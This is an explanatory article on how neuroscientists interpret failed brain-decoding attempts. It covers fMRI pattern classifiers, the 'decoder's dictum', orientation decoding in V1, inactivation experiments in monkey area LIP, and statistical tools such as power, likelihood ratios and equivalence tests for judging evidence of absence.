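# Null results in brain decoding and the inference that a representation is absent

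## How brain decoding works and what a null result is

In brain decoding, researchers use recordings of brain activity to predict what a person or animal is seeing, remembering or deciding. They first train a classifier, a statistical procedure that sorts examples into categories, on recordings whose category they already know. They then test it on recordings left out of the training. If it picks the right category more often than guessing would, the recorded activity differs systematically between the categories.

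Sometimes the classifier does no better than guessing. Neuroscientists call this a null result, and some have read it as evidence that the brain area does not hold the information. That reading matters in debates about memory and consciousness, where part of the argument rests on what researchers could not decode from a given area. Researchers who study artificial neural networks make a similar inference. They train classifiers, called probes, on a network's internal activations, and a probe's failure may suggest that the network lacks the concept. How much a failure supports such conclusions depends on how decoding works.

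### What the recordings measure

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygenation, so it tracks neural activity indirectly and a few seconds late. The scanner returns one number every second or two for each voxel, a block of tissue typically 2 to 3 mm wide. Even a block this small is crowded. A 3 mm voxel in primary visual cortex (V1), where signals from the eyes first reach the cortex, contains something like 40,000 neurons, according to a figure cited by de-Wit, Alexander and colleagues (2016), in *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?*

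Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltages at the scalp, and magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures magnetic fields just outside the head. Both track brain activity millisecond by millisecond, but their signals arise from the coordinated activity of millions of neurons. Electrodes inside the brain record the impulses of individual neurons with the same precision in time. However, each electrode samples only a tiny volume of tissue around its tip (Kragel, Carter and Huettel, 2012, *What Makes a Pattern?*).

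Decoding works the same way for all of these recordings. Each trial yields a list of numbers, one per voxel, sensor or neuron, and the classifier uses the whole list. Methods that use the pattern across the list, instead of its average, are called multivariate pattern analysis (MVPA).

### An experiment with two gratings

*Predicting the orientation of invisible stimuli* (Haynes and Rees, 2005) reports one of the simplest decoding experiments. Four people lay in an fMRI scanner and looked at a grating, a ring-shaped patch of stripes tilted 45 degrees to the left or right. Each tilt stayed on for a 30-second block, and each of the eight scanning runs contained two blocks of each tilt. The experimenters selected the 100 voxels in each person's V1 that responded most strongly to the gratings, regardless of tilt. Each brain image became a list of 100 numbers with a known label, "left" or "right".

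An invented example illustrates the next step. It has two voxels, six training trials, and four test trials from a separate run.

| Run | Tilt shown | Voxel 1 | Voxel 2 | Average | Voxel 1 minus voxel 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | left | 6 | 4 | 5 | +2 |
| Training | left | 9 | 6 | 7.5 | +3 |
| Training | left | 3 | 2 | 2.5 | +1 |
| Training | right | 4 | 6 | 5 | −2 |
| Training | right | 6 | 9 | 7.5 | −3 |
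| Training | right | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | −1 |
| Test | left | 5 | 4 | 4.5 | +1 |
| Test | left | 7 | 8 | 7.5 | −1 |
| Test | right | 3 | 5 | 4 | −2 |
| Test | right | 6 | 8 | 7 | −2 |

The average of the two voxels is useless here, since the left and right training trials have exactly the same averages. Either voxel alone does a little better, since a cutoff of 5 on either one classifies four of the six training trials correctly. But both voxels rise and fall together from trial to trial, and this shared fluctuation obscures the small difference due to tilt. A linear classifier multiplies each voxel's value by a weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold. With a weight of +1 for voxel 1 and −1 for voxel 2, the shared fluctuation mostly cancels, and every left trial in the training set scores above zero and every right trial below it. Linear discriminant analysis, the classifier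 that Haynes and Rees used, produces these equal and opposite weights for these six trials.

*Decoding Patterns of Human Brain Activity* (Tong and Pratte, 2012) shows the same situation as a graph. Each trial is a point, each voxel is an axis, and training finds the straight line that best separates the two groups of points. With 100 voxels, the graph has 100 dimensions and the line becomes a flat boundary, but the decoder still computes a weighted sum.

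A classifier with many weights can fit accidents of its training data, so only its accuracy on the test trials counts. In the toy example, the rule gets three of the four test trials right, an accuracy of 75%. Chance level, the accuracy expected of a classifier with no information, is 50% when two categories are equally frequent. Guessing by coin flip would get at least three of four trials right 31% of the time, but it would reach at least 75% on 40 independent trials only about once in 900 attempts. A null result is an accuracy that is not reliably above chance, so the toy experiment's result is null despite the 75% accuracy.

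Haynes and Rees had far more data. They trained on seven runs (238 images of each tilt), tested on the eighth (34 of each), and repeated this until every run had served once as the test, a procedure called cross-validation. The single best voxel was around 60% accurate. With 20 to 50 voxels, accuracy levelled off at around 80% and was reliably above chance in all four people.

Accuracies much closer to chance can also be reliable. *Deconstructing multivariate decoding for the study of brain function* (Hebart and Baker, 2017) explains that accuracy depends heavily on choices such as how many images the experimenter averages before classification, so a low accuracy need not mean a small effect in the brain.

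Kamitani and Tong (2005), in *Decoding the visual and subjective contents of the human brain*, reported a null result for decoding orientation from MT+, an area that responds strongly to motion. They tried to decode eight orientations using weighted sums of signals from 3 mm voxels. With V1 and its neighbour V2 together, the typical error was 18 to 31 degrees, depending on the person. With MT+, it was 53.2 degrees, and random guessing would have given 52.8. Kamitani and Tong took this to fit the idea that MT+ is more sensitive to motion than to form. That reading is plausible, and the success in V1 and V2 rules out a general fault in the scanner or the classifier. But MT+ could still hold orientation in some arrangement that 3 mm voxels blur away.

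Some recent work separates null results into two kinds. *Spatiotemporal characterisation of information coding in the multiple demand network*, a 2026 study that decoded fMRI and MEG recordings, classifies each result as evidence for above-chance accuracy, evidence for chance accuracy, or insufficient evidence either way. Under the older convention, the last two would both count as null results.

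### Why patterns replaced averages

Before MVPA, researchers usually analysed fMRI data by testing whether a voxel or a region responded more in one condition than in another. The fusiform face area, a patch on the underside of the temporal lobe, got its name this way. It responds more to faces than to other things, and many researchers concluded that it was a specialised module for faces. But averaging over a region can hide differences between conditions, because if half the voxels respond more to faces and half respond less by the same amount, the average doesn't change.

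The study that did most to change practice was *Distributed and Overlapping Representations of Faces and Objects in Ventral Temporal Cortex*, published by Haxby, Gobbini and colleagues in 2001. They showed six people pictures of faces, houses, cats, bottles, scissors, shoes, chairs and scrambled images. They split each person's data into odd and even runs and, instead of training a classifier, measured how well the patterns in the two halves correlated. A comparison counted as correct if, for example, the pattern for faces in the even runs correlated more strongly with the pattern for faces in the odd runs than with the pattern for houses. They found that 96% of pairwise comparisons were correct, where chance was 50%.

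For each pair of categories, Haxby and colleagues then removed every voxel that responded most strongly to either one. For faces, this removed the cortex that the older method had identified. Accuracy across all categories fell only to 94%, and for faces it stayed at 100%. Blurring in the scanner could have smeared the strong responses into neighbouring voxels, so they removed the neighbours as well. This removed 58% of the voxels on average, and accuracy was still 92%. Weak responses well outside the face-selective region were enough to tell faces from other things.

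Haynes and Rees found the contrast between the two methods within a single dataset. Averaging activity over V1, the part of the cortex best known for responding to tilt, gave a null result, with no detectable difference between the two tilts. But the pattern of activity across the same area distinguished them with 80% accuracy.

The move from analyzing averages to MVPA changed the question from whether a region is activated to whether its activity carries information. Hebart and Baker imagine a region that is always active except when an object appears. Objects never activate this region, but its inactivity always indicates that one is present.

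### Information, representation and use

Researchers have drawn three conclusions from null results: that the information is not present in an area, that the area does not represent it, and that the brain does not use it. One of these can be true when another is false, and each requires different evidence.

Information is the least demanding of the three notions. Activity carries information about tilt if it differs statistically between tilts. Hebart and Baker note that such a difference does not show whether the area passes it on to other areas or whether it affects behaviour.

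Representation asks for more. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, define it as an internal state that carries information and plays a role in the system on the basis of that information. On this definition a difference that only an experimenter with a scanner can exploit is not a representation. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Cognitive computational neuroscience*, draw the line in the same place: decoding shows that the information is there, and the word "representing" adds a claim about its function that needs evidence of its own. (Many researchers treat successful decoding as strong evidence of representation anyway, a principle that Ritchie and colleagues call the decoder's dictum and reject.)

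A state is used on a given occasion if some further process draws on it and something changes as a result. The direct test is to alter the activity and observe the effect on behaviour, as Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen (2019) recommend. They include use in the meaning of representation, which is reasonable as a general account of what representations are for. When judging a single experiment, it helps to separate representation from use, because a state with a standing role in the system, such as the memory of a person's name, may not be used during the task.

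In a second experiment, Haynes and Rees found that V1 carried information about a grating's tilt that people could not use to report it. They flashed each grating for 17 milliseconds at a time between long presentations of a masking pattern, so that participants could not see which way it tilted. When asked to guess, participants were right 50.3% of the time, while the classifier, working from their V1 activity, was right about 57% of the time. Earlier experiments had found that gratings too fine to see still produce aftereffects, which are shifts in how later stimuli look, so some visual process probably does respond to orientations that people cannot report. Anyone claiming that the brain does not use a piece of information therefore has to specify the purpose.

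Representation and use both require information. If the activity in an area carries no information about tilt, it cannot represent tilt, and no other area can get the tilt from it. But an area may carry information that nothing uses. A null result therefore counts against representation or use only insofar as it supports the claim that the information is absent, which is the claim most open to doubt.

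Kravitz, Peng and Baker decoded the spatial layout of visual scenes from the parahippocampal place area, a region that responds strongly to scenes, but failed to decode the scenes' semantic content. They argued that the region represents layout and not meaning. De-Wit and colleagues accept that the result lends this some support, but object that the meaning of a scene might depend on very few neurons, too few to change the signal of a whole voxel. The success with layout shows that the recording and analysis were working, which makes the failure with meaning more informative than it would be alone, though it does not show that these methods would have detected such a sparse code.

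### What has to hold before a content can be decoded

*Decoding the neural mechanisms of human tool use*, an fMRI study of movement, gives three possible explanations for an accuracy of 50%. The region may take no part in the task. It may take part in both conditions in the same way, so that its activity carries no information about the difference between them. Or its activity may differ between the conditions in a way that the classifier cannot detect. The study had selected regions that were active during the task, so it could reasonably set aside the explanation that they were not involved. The paper concedes that a difference the classifier missed was hard to exclude.

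A decoder can miss such a difference. Even when the brain holds a content, accuracy rises above chance only if four conditions are all met. If any one fails, accuracy stays near chance, as it would if the content were absent.

1. The brain holds the content as activity, in the recorded place and at the recorded time. A memory that resides in the strength of connections between neurons, or in the area next door, need not make any difference to the activity under study.
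2. The difference survives the measurement. Neurons that respond to left and right tilts may lie so evenly mixed that every voxel gives the same signal for both. *Multi-Voxel Decoding and the Topography of Maintained Information During Visual Working Memory*, a 2016 review, warns that a failure to decode may reflect this kind of layout and not absence.
3. The classifier can read the form that the content takes. Kragel and colleagues simulated a signal that existed only in the way voxels varied together, with nothing in any voxel by itself. A linear classifier missed it and a non-linear one found it.
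4. There are enough data. Tong and Pratte point out that more samples give a better estimate of the boundary between categories, and that voxels with no relevant signal add noise and can lower accuracy. With too few trials an experiment has little statistical power, meaning little chance of detecting a difference that is really there.

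## Why successful decoding does not show what the brain uses

When all four conditions hold, a classifier scores above chance, and the recorded activity carries information about the content. Many neuroscientists further conclude that the area represents the content, or even that the brain uses it. This inference also matters for null results, because if high accuracy reliably showed what an area represents, accuracy at chance would be at least some evidence of what it does not represent.

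### The argument for the decoder's dictum

The inference from decoding to representation is called the decoder's dictum. Few papers defend it explicitly, but Ritchie and colleagues find that many of the field's central papers rely on it. Kriegeskorte and Bandettini, for instance, defined decoding in 2007 as "the reading out of representational content from measured activity". Kamitani and Tong suggested that their method for decoding orientation might extend to many types of mental content. A milder form of the inference persists in *Spatiotemporal characterisation of information coding in the multiple demand network*, which describes its decoding accuracies as the "coding" of information, a word that suggests more than a statistical difference.

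Ritchie and colleagues reconstruct the reasoning in four steps:

1. Decoding above chance shows that activity differs between the conditions.
2. If the brain represents something in its activity, some procedure must be able to recover it, because other parts of the brain have to.
3. A representation is a state that carries information about whatever reliably causes it, in a format that lets the state do its job.
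4. A linear classifier works enough like the brain's own way of reading activity that whatever the classifier can extract, the brain could extract too.

A neuron works much like a linear classifier. It receives signals from many other neurons through connections of different strengths, adds them up, and fires if the total is high enough. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, conclude that if a linear classifier can decode something, a single neuron that receives enough of the pattern could also read it out. Researchers sometimes call such information "explicit".

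The most persuasive argument for the dictum starts from the fact that much of the information in the brain is not explicit. The eye's output contains all the visual information the brain receives, including whether the animal in view is a cat or a dog. But the retinal patterns for different cats and different dogs are so entangled that no weighted sum separates them. If a linear classifier can tell cats from dogs using activity further along in the visual system, earlier stages have presumably untangled the patterns, and it would be odd for the brain to do that without using the result.

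Kriegeskorte and Douglas attach conditions to it, however. A classifier trained and tested on one picture of a cat and one of a dog would succeed even with recordings from the retina, since any two pictures produce different patterns there. Using more pictures does not help if the same ones appear in training and in the test. The classifier has to sort pictures of cats and dogs that were not used in training. Even then, the result does not show which feature separates the two animals (it might be the shape of the ears), and it only weakly constrains theories of what the region computes. Kriegeskorte co-authored the 2007 definition, and this later position is much more cautious.

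### What a linear classifier can pick up

Ritchie and colleagues grant that neurons could plausibly compute a weighted sum, but they object that the classifier and the brain may use different features of the activity. Training searches for any weights that separate the conditions in the recordings, without favouring those that the brain's own connections apply, which is why they call linear classifiers "informationally greedy". In fMRI, the classifier's inputs also differ from the brain's, because no neuron receives the blood-oxygen signal of a voxel.

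Classifiers can also pick up signals that are not distributed patterns. Davis and colleagues simulated fMRI data with a univariate signal, one that is present without combining voxels. A classifier decoded it reliably, although analyses of average activation did not detect it. Above-chance decoding therefore does not even establish that the information lies in a distributed pattern.

De-Wit and colleagues reach a similar view from Claude Shannon's theory of communication, in which a signal passes from a transmitter through a channel to a receiver. They argue that decoding studies put the experimenter in the place of the receiver, when the receiver that matters is the rest of the cortex. They illustrate this with a thermostat that controls a heater through a wire. One kind of heater runs for as long as current flows in the wire. Another kind switches on or off at each pulse of current and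 stays that way until the next pulse. Measuring whether current is flowing shows whether the heater is on only if it is the first kind, so an engineer has to know how the heater responds to current before interpreting the measurement.

V1's plausible receivers are the visual areas it sends signals to, such as V2 and MT. If some feature of V1 activity never affected any of them, an experimenter might still predict the stimulus, or even the animal's behaviour, from that feature. De-Wit and colleagues would not call such activity information, though on the purely statistical definition it carries information that nothing uses.

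The comparison with neurons can also mislead when decoding fails. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (2024) expresses doubt that representations must be linearly decodable. Individual neurons compute nonlinear functions of their inputs, and populations can use features that a linear classifier would miss. If so, linear decodability is neither sufficient nor necessary for representation.

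### Three explanations of orientation decoding in V1

V1 is a good place to test the objection because physiologists know how its neurons respond to orientation. Each neuron responds best to lines of a particular tilt, and neurons with the same preference sit together in columns. In humans, the sequence of columns repeats about every 2 mm. A 3 mm voxel should therefore average across the preferences, yet Kamitani and Tong decoded orientation from voxels of this size.

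They attributed their success to uneven sampling. Columns are irregular, so a voxel may happen to contain slightly more neurons that prefer left tilts than right tilts. Each voxel's bias would be tiny, but a classifier could combine the biases of many voxels. On this account, the decoder reads V1's columns, though heavily blurred, which is close to what the dictum requires.

A rival explanation is that the classifier uses a pattern much larger than the columns. V1 contains a map of the visual field, in which neighbouring parts of the retina send their signals to neighbouring parts of V1 (de Lange and Ekman, 2018, *Framing orientation selectivity*). Several fMRI studies found that the tilt a voxel responds to most depends on its position in this map. Voxels tend to respond most to lines that point towards the centre of gaze, so those that cover the region straight above the centre respond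 most to vertical lines, and those that cover the region to its left or right respond most to horizontal ones. A classifier could use this bias without any access to columns.

Carlson proposed in 2014 that the bias comes from the edges of the picture. Where a grating's stripes meet the border of the display, the border adds other orientations to the image, in amounts that depend on the angle between it and the stripes. Roth, Heeger and Merriam (2018), in *Stimulus vignetting and orientation selectivity in human visual cortex*, examined this effect with a computer model of V1. At each point of the model's map, they added together the responses of neurons preferring different orientations, covering the full range. This ought to have removed any orientation preference, but the simulated voxels still preferred lines pointing towards the centre, as real voxels do.

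Roth and colleagues then tested the idea in the scanner. People viewed gratings with the same tilts through either a set of concentric rings or a set of wedges. With rings, voxels responded most strongly to lines that pointed towards the centre. With wedges, the same voxels' preferred orientations shifted by 90 degrees. A classifier trained on ring displays did well on other ring displays but scored below chance on wedge displays. When the researchers shifted the labels of one set by 90 degrees, accuracy recovered almost completely. The classifier had depended on how the stripes met the borders, which matches the tilt of the stripes only as long as the borders stay the same.

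That experiment did not rule out other sources of orientation information, and there is evidence for some. Alink, Krugliak and colleagues (2013), in *fMRI orientation decoding in V1 does not require global maps*, had already reported decoding orientation without relying on a map spanning all of V1. Later, Roth, Kay and Merriam (2022), in *Natural scene sampling reveals reliable coarse-scale orientation tuning in human V1*, found an orientation signal that edges could not explain. They used data from eight people who each viewed 9,000 to 10,000 photographs over 30 to 40 scanning sessions. For every V1 voxel, they fitted one model that could weight each orientation separately and a simpler one that pooled all orientations, so any orientation preference in the simpler model had to be a by-product of edges and similar changes in contrast.

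Averaged over all voxels, the orientation model and the simpler model each explained about 3% of the variation in responses to new pictures. But the orientation model had 57 adjustable parameters and the simpler model had 8. Extra parameters are a handicap when the data are noisy, and the orientation model did relatively better in voxels with a cleaner signal. The preferred tilts it recovered changed smoothly across V1 and pointed roughly towards the centre of gaze, whereas a chance sampling of columns would have scattered them. Human V1 therefore seems to have a real large-scale orientation map in addition to its columns, though in many earlier experiments the edges of the display could have produced much of the signal.

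Nobody in this dispute doubted that V1 represents orientation, because single-neuron recordings had shown it long before. Decoding gave the right answer about V1, but researchers disagreed for some seventeen years about which difference the decoders were detecting, even though V1 is perhaps the best-understood area of the cortex. Researchers have much less to check a decoder against in an area where nobody has recorded from neurons.

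The dispute also gives a specific reason to doubt the null result for orientation in MT+. If decoding in V1 depends largely on edges and a large-scale map, it could fail in an area whose neurons represent orientation but have no such large-scale bias.

### Motion in V1 and MT+

Motion can be decoded more accurately from a brain area where fewer neurons are sensitive to it. Most neurons in MT+, also called V5, respond selectively to the direction of motion. Fewer than half of V1's neurons are sensitive to motion, and V1 has columns for orientation but none for direction. Yet Seymour and colleagues decoded visual motion with 86% accuracy from V1 and only 65% from MT+. They declined to draw strong conclusions because the two areas might differ in their underlying organisation. A likely explanation, which Ritchie and colleagues cite, is a direction-related response bias that other researchers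 found in V1, V2 and V3 but not in MT+.

Ritchie and colleagues use this case against a more modest version of the dictum, which grants that almost any area carries a little information about almost anything but holds that only the area with the highest decoding accuracy represents the content. Under this rule, V1 would represent motion and MT+, which most visual scientists regard as specialised for motion, would not. The rule also counts low accuracy as evidence against representation, and a noisier experiment could easily have returned a null result for MT+.

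### What a decodable pattern is about

Even when a pattern represents something, a classifier's labels may misdescribe what it represents. Gessell, Geib and De Brigard, in *Multivariate pattern analysis and the search for neural representations*, imagine a neuroscientist who shows people pictures of living and non-living things and trains a classifier to distinguish them. The classifier succeeds, but the neuroscientist dies before reporting the result. A colleague finds the brain data and the pictures without their labels. Every living thing in the set happens to be small and every non-living thing large, so the colleague assumes the experiment was about size. A classifier trained on the same patterns with the labels "small" and "large" does exactly as well. The data don't show whether the area represents life, size, both or neither.

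Haxby and colleagues interpreted patterns in ventral temporal cortex, on the underside of the brain, as representations of faces, cats, bottles and other categories. A decade later, Konkle and Oliva found that patterns there also differed according to whether the pictured object was larger or smaller than a person in real life. The pattern attributed to bottles might therefore represent bottles, small objects, or some mixture of the two.

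The obvious remedy is a new experiment with large animals and small tools. Gessell and colleagues agree that this experiment should be done, but reply that some other property could always correlate with the labels. This is a weak argument against decoding in particular, because one could say the same about single-neuron recordings or any other evidence about what a state represents. Each control also eliminates a real alternative. But the argument does imply that a claim about content can be no more specific than the controls behind it.

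Gessell and colleagues raise a different difficulty, which is that representations can be wrong. A person who mistakes a distant cat for a dog represents a dog when no dog is there. If a classifier labels the pattern for a cow "non-living", the brain might have misrepresented the cow as non-living, the area might represent size and have correctly registered the cow as large, or the classifier might have made a mistake. One way to narrow this down is to analyse the trials on which people answer wrongly and see whether the pattern matches the picture or the mistaken answer. Gessell and colleagues are sceptical of this method, since people also err because they are tired or press the wrong button, but they do not claim to have ruled it out.

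Their remaining example shows how a near-chance output can mislead. A classifier trained only on cats and dogs has to label everything a cat or a dog. If it separates them by friendliness, it will label a friendly-looking teddy bear a dog with high confidence, but its output will be near chance for a rabbit that is equally friendly and aloof, although a rabbit has far more in common with both animals than a teddy bear does. Similarly, if the output in a memory experiment is near chance for two associated items, the person may have recalled neither of them, or both. Many researchers now add a third, neutral category, which helps to separate these cases.

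To identify the code the brain uses, researchers often describe stimuli by a set of features, show that these features predict brain activity for new stimuli, and infer that the brain encodes the features. A simulation with two ways of writing numbers shows why this inference can fail. Each whole number from 0 to 99,999 can be written with five decimal digits or 17 binary digits, counting leading zeros. The binary digits represent the activity of 17 voxels, and the decimal digits represent the features that the researcher believes the brain encodes. A linear regression, fitted to 90% of the numbers, predicts the binary pattern of each remaining number from its decimal digits. The simulation then compares each prediction with the actual binary patterns of all the remaining numbers. On average, the correct pattern ranked at the 70th percentile for similarity, whereas it would rank at about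 the 50th if the predictions were useless.

Decimal digits can partly predict binary digits, even though binary numbers contain no decimal digits, because both systems describe the same quantities. In 17-digit binary, for example, the first digit is 1 for every number from 65,536 upwards, so it must be 1 for any five-digit decimal number that starts with 7, 8 or 9. In the same way, sensory features such as colour and sound could predict the brain's response to a word even if the brain stored the word's meaning in different terms, as long as the two were systematically related. Successful prediction rules out a purely arbitrary relation between the features and the brain's code, but it does not identify the code.

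### Links between decoding and behaviour

If the brain uses the information that a decoder finds, the quality of that information should be related to how well people perform. Williams, Dang and Kanwisher (2007), in *Only some spatial patterns of fMRI response are read out*, tested this while people discriminated between shapes. They could decode the shape's category both from early visual areas, which contain maps of the visual field, and from the lateral occipital complex (LOC), a later region that responds to objects. But the pattern was stronger for correct answers than for mistakes only in the LOC. Williams and colleagues concluded that the brain reads out only some of the patterns that fMRI reveals.

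The result is good evidence that decodable patterns differ in their relation to behaviour, but weaker evidence about which of them the brain uses. A lapse of attention could both blur the pattern in the LOC and cause a wrong answer, without the blurred pattern causing the error. Performance must also depend in some way on activity in the early visual areas, since visual signals reach the LOC largely through them, even though the particular pattern that fMRI could measure there did not track performance.

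Other studies have compared decoders with people more closely. Philiastides and Sajda used EEG to compare how a classifier's accuracy and people's accuracy changed with task difficulty, and found no significant difference. Ritchie and colleagues regard such links as valuable but not enough to show that the brain uses the decoded information. A region can carry information that closely tracks what the brain is using elsewhere without contributing anything itself. Its information may also be in a format that has to change before it can guide behaviour.

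Their remedy is to add a psychological model, an account of how people get from an internal state to a response, and to test its predictions against the structure of the brain activity. Carlson, Ritchie and colleagues did this with reaction times. According to signal detection theory, a standard account of how people judge uncertain evidence, a decision is easier the farther the evidence lies from the boundary between two answers. By extension, it should also be faster. In the toy example with two voxels, where the boundary was zero, a trial that scored +3 should produce a faster "left" than one that scored +1. In two studies, one with fMRI and one with MEG, people categorised objects faster when the brain pattern lay farther from the classifier's boundary.

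Similarity judgements provide another test. Sha and colleagues asked people how similar they found many animals and objects, and compared the answers with how similar the corresponding patterns were in different parts of the brain. Where the two matched, a single dimension explained the match best, and it seemed to run gradually from inanimate to animate. A classifier with two labels would have shown that animate and inanimate things differ, but would not have revealed the gradation.

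Results like these are harder to dismiss as accidents of greedy classification. There is no particular reason why an arbitrary difference between conditions, such as one produced by the edges of a grating, should predict how quickly someone responds to each picture. Ritchie and colleagues present these results as a way forward, without claiming that they settle what the brain represents. They are right to be cautious, because their own objection to behavioural links still partly applies. If an area received a faithful copy of the signal that drives the decision, distances in the copy would predict reaction times just as well.

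### Decisions after an area falls silent

Experimenters can test whether the brain depends on some activity by removing it. Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016) did this in *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, using two monkeys trained to watch a moving pattern for about a second and then report its direction by looking at one of two targets. The researchers recorded from area MT, part of the motion-sensitive region discussed above, and from the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), a part of the parietal cortex involved in planning eye movements. LIP activity gradually rises or falls as evidence for a choice accumulates, which had made LIP a leading candidate for where such decisions form.

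They measured how well the activity of single neurons predicted the monkey's choice when the stimulus gave no clue. This measure, choice probability, works like a one-neuron decoder. A value of 0.5 means the neuron is uninformative, and 1 means it predicts the choice perfectly. MT neurons averaged 0.54 and LIP neurons 0.70. Based on decodability, one would have expected the loss of LIP to impair decisions more than the loss of MT.

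The researchers then injected muscimol, a drug that temporarily silences neurons, into one area at a time, and checked with electrodes that the neurons near the injection had stopped firing.

| | MT | LIP |
|---|---|---|
| Average choice probability | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Inactivation sessions | 6 | 21 |
| Loss of sensitivity to motion direction | 68.5% | 3.7% (not significant) |

With MT silenced, the monkeys' performance recovered as soon as the experimenters moved the pattern to a part of the visual field that the drug had not affected, so drowsiness did not cause the impairment. Silencing LIP barely impaired their motion judgments, although the drug did affect other behavior. When the monkeys could choose freely between two remembered targets, they chose the one on the side opposite the silenced area about 9% less often, and their eye movements to that side became less accurate.

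Katz and colleagues inferred that the decision signals in LIP are not critical for this kind of decision. The signals might arrive as feedback from areas that have already made the choice, or develop as a side effect of long training. *Decoupled choice-driven and stimulus-related activity in parietal neurons* likewise warns that choice probabilities in general may come from signals sent down from higher areas rather than from any contribution the neurons make to the judgement.

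But the finding about LIP is itself a null result, and an area can contribute to a decision even if silencing it changes nothing. Other areas may carry the same signal or take over when it is silenced, or the drug may reach too few of the relevant neurons. Katz and colleagues considered these possibilities. They looked for compensation within and across sessions and found no sign of it. They also ran six sessions with both targets on the side served by the silenced LIP, to limit help from the other half of the brain, and again saw no clear change. They still left open the possibility that other areas had made LIP unnecessary for the task.

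Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022) investigated this possibility in four monkeys in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*. Two monkeys judged the direction of moving dots, and two judged which of two targets had appeared first. The experimenters first mapped how far the decision-related neurons extended in each animal's LIP, then silenced about one and a half times the volume that Katz and colleagues had silenced. They used muscimol in three monkeys. In the fourth, they used a virus to give the neurons a receptor that shuts them down when the animal receives a particular drug.

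This time silencing changed the monkeys' decisions. In the first 100 trials of the first session, all four chose the target opposite the silenced area less often than before. In the sessions with a clear effect, they were right about 60% of the time when that target was correct, and 80 to 100% of the time when the other one was. The bias then faded and had almost gone by trial 500, although the silenced neurons had not recovered. It was also weaker in later sessions in the three monkeys that received muscimol. At the end of the session, two of the monkeys chose between treats on the left and right, and still strongly favoured one side. The monkeys seem to have compensated only in the decisions they had been practising.

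An average over a whole session could easily hide an effect that lasts a few hundred trials. This may explain part of the disagreement between the two experiments, although Katz and colleagues looked for changes within sessions. Jeurissen and colleagues suspect that the smaller injections spared enough of LIP for the remaining neurons to compensate faster. They also note that the very visible moving elements in the earlier experiment may have given the monkeys less reason to accumulate evidence over time, which is LIP's supposed function.

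Their result does not establish that LIP has the role once assigned to it. The consistent effect was a bias towards one side, much as if the monkeys had come to expect one answer more often. Any loss of sensitivity to the evidence varied from animal to animal. One might expect this after silencing LIP in only one half of the brain, since the other half also has access to the evidence for both answers. But it remains unclear how much of the evidence-gathering LIP does.

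A positive result from inactivation can also mislead. As Jeurissen and colleagues point out, an animal may lose an ability because silencing one area disrupts another that depends on it, which neurologists call diaschisis. Combining the two methods can help. *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex* reports measurements of choice probability in MT and in V4, an area that responds to form, before and after silencing the local neurons. The measurements used local field potentials, slow voltage changes that reflect the combined activity of many cells. Any relationship with choice that remains after the local neurons stop firing must come from somewhere else.

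## How much a failed decoding attempt counts against presence

To test whether a decoding accuracy is statistically significant, researchers calculate the probability that a classifier would do at least as well by luck if the brain activity carried no information. This probability is the p-value, and by convention a result is significant if its p-value is below 5%. A low p-value is evidence that the activity carries information, but a high p-value is not evidence that it carries none, because the calculation doesn't include how often the same result would occur if the information were there.

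In *Using Bayes factor hypothesis testing in neuroscience to establish evidence of absence*, Keysers, Gazzola and Wagenmakers (2020) use simulations to show that a high p-value is not evidence of no effect. They repeatedly drew random samples from a population with no effect and tested each sample for one. If high p-values were such evidence, larger samples should have produced more of them. Instead, p-values of every size were equally common, whether a sample contained five measurements or a hundred.

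### Power and the likelihood ratio

The value of a null result depends on the experiment's power, or how often it would have succeeded if the information had been there.

Suppose the activity in some area would let a classifier choose correctly between two categories 55% of the time, and an experimenter tests it on 100 independent trials. Guessing gets 58 or more right 6.7% of the time and 59 or more right 4.4% of the time, so a significant result at the 5% level requires at least 59. A classifier with a true accuracy of 55% gets that many right in only about 24% of experiments (a power of 0.24), so the experiment would miss the information about three times out of four.

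A null result is therefore likely either way. It happens 96% of the time if accuracy is at chance and 76% of the time if accuracy is 55%. According to what philosophers of science call the law of likelihood, an observation favours one hypothesis over another if it is more probable under that hypothesis, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures how strongly. Here the ratio is about 1.3 to 1 in favour of chance, which is very weak evidence.

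With 1,000 trials, the experimenter needs 527 correct for a significant result. Power rises to about 0.93, so a null result would occur only 7% of the time if the true accuracy were 55%. A null result is therefore about 14 times as likely if the true accuracy is at chance as it is if the true accuracy is 55%.

Each null result favours chance-level decoding to some degree, so the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is literally wrong about both experiments, though it is a good warning about the smaller one.

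Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, objects to the view that failing to find evidence counts only when finding it was highly expected. Geologists who study the distant past rarely expect to find evidence, yet they argue from its absence. According to Brewer, they do so because such arguments give them a framework for investigating auxiliary hypotheses. A null result in decoding may well be useful in the same way, since it can prompt someone to check the recording or try another classifier. But under the law of likelihood, a failure is evidence of absence even when success wasn't highly expected, though the evidence is weak if success was only a little more likely with the information than without it.

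The label "null result" also discards information. Scores of 50 and 58 correct out of 100 trials are both null results. If the only alternative to chance is a true accuracy of 55%, a score of 50 favours chance by 1.7 to 1, while a score of 58 favours the alternative by 3 to 1. A decoding attempt reported only as "failed" may therefore be evidence that the information is present.

### Equivalence tests

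An equivalence test reverses the usual starting assumption that there is no effect. The researcher chooses a margin, the smallest effect worth caring about, assumes that the true effect is at least that large, and tries to reject this assumption. In *Improving Inferences About Null Effects With Bayes Factors And Equivalence Tests*, Lakens, McLatchie and colleagues present equivalence tests and Bayes factors as two ways to evaluate whether an effect is absent. The method comes from clinical trials, where researchers use it to show that a cheaper or gentler treatment works about as well as the established one.

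The researcher calculates a 90% confidence interval and checks whether all of it lies within the margin. For example, chance might be 50% and the smallest accuracy that matters 55%. If a classifier gets 50 of 100 trials right, the interval runs from about 42% to 58%, so the experiment has not excluded 55%. If it gets 500 of 1,000 right, the interval runs from about 47% to 53%, and the researcher can conclude that accuracy exceeds chance by less than 5 points, if at all.

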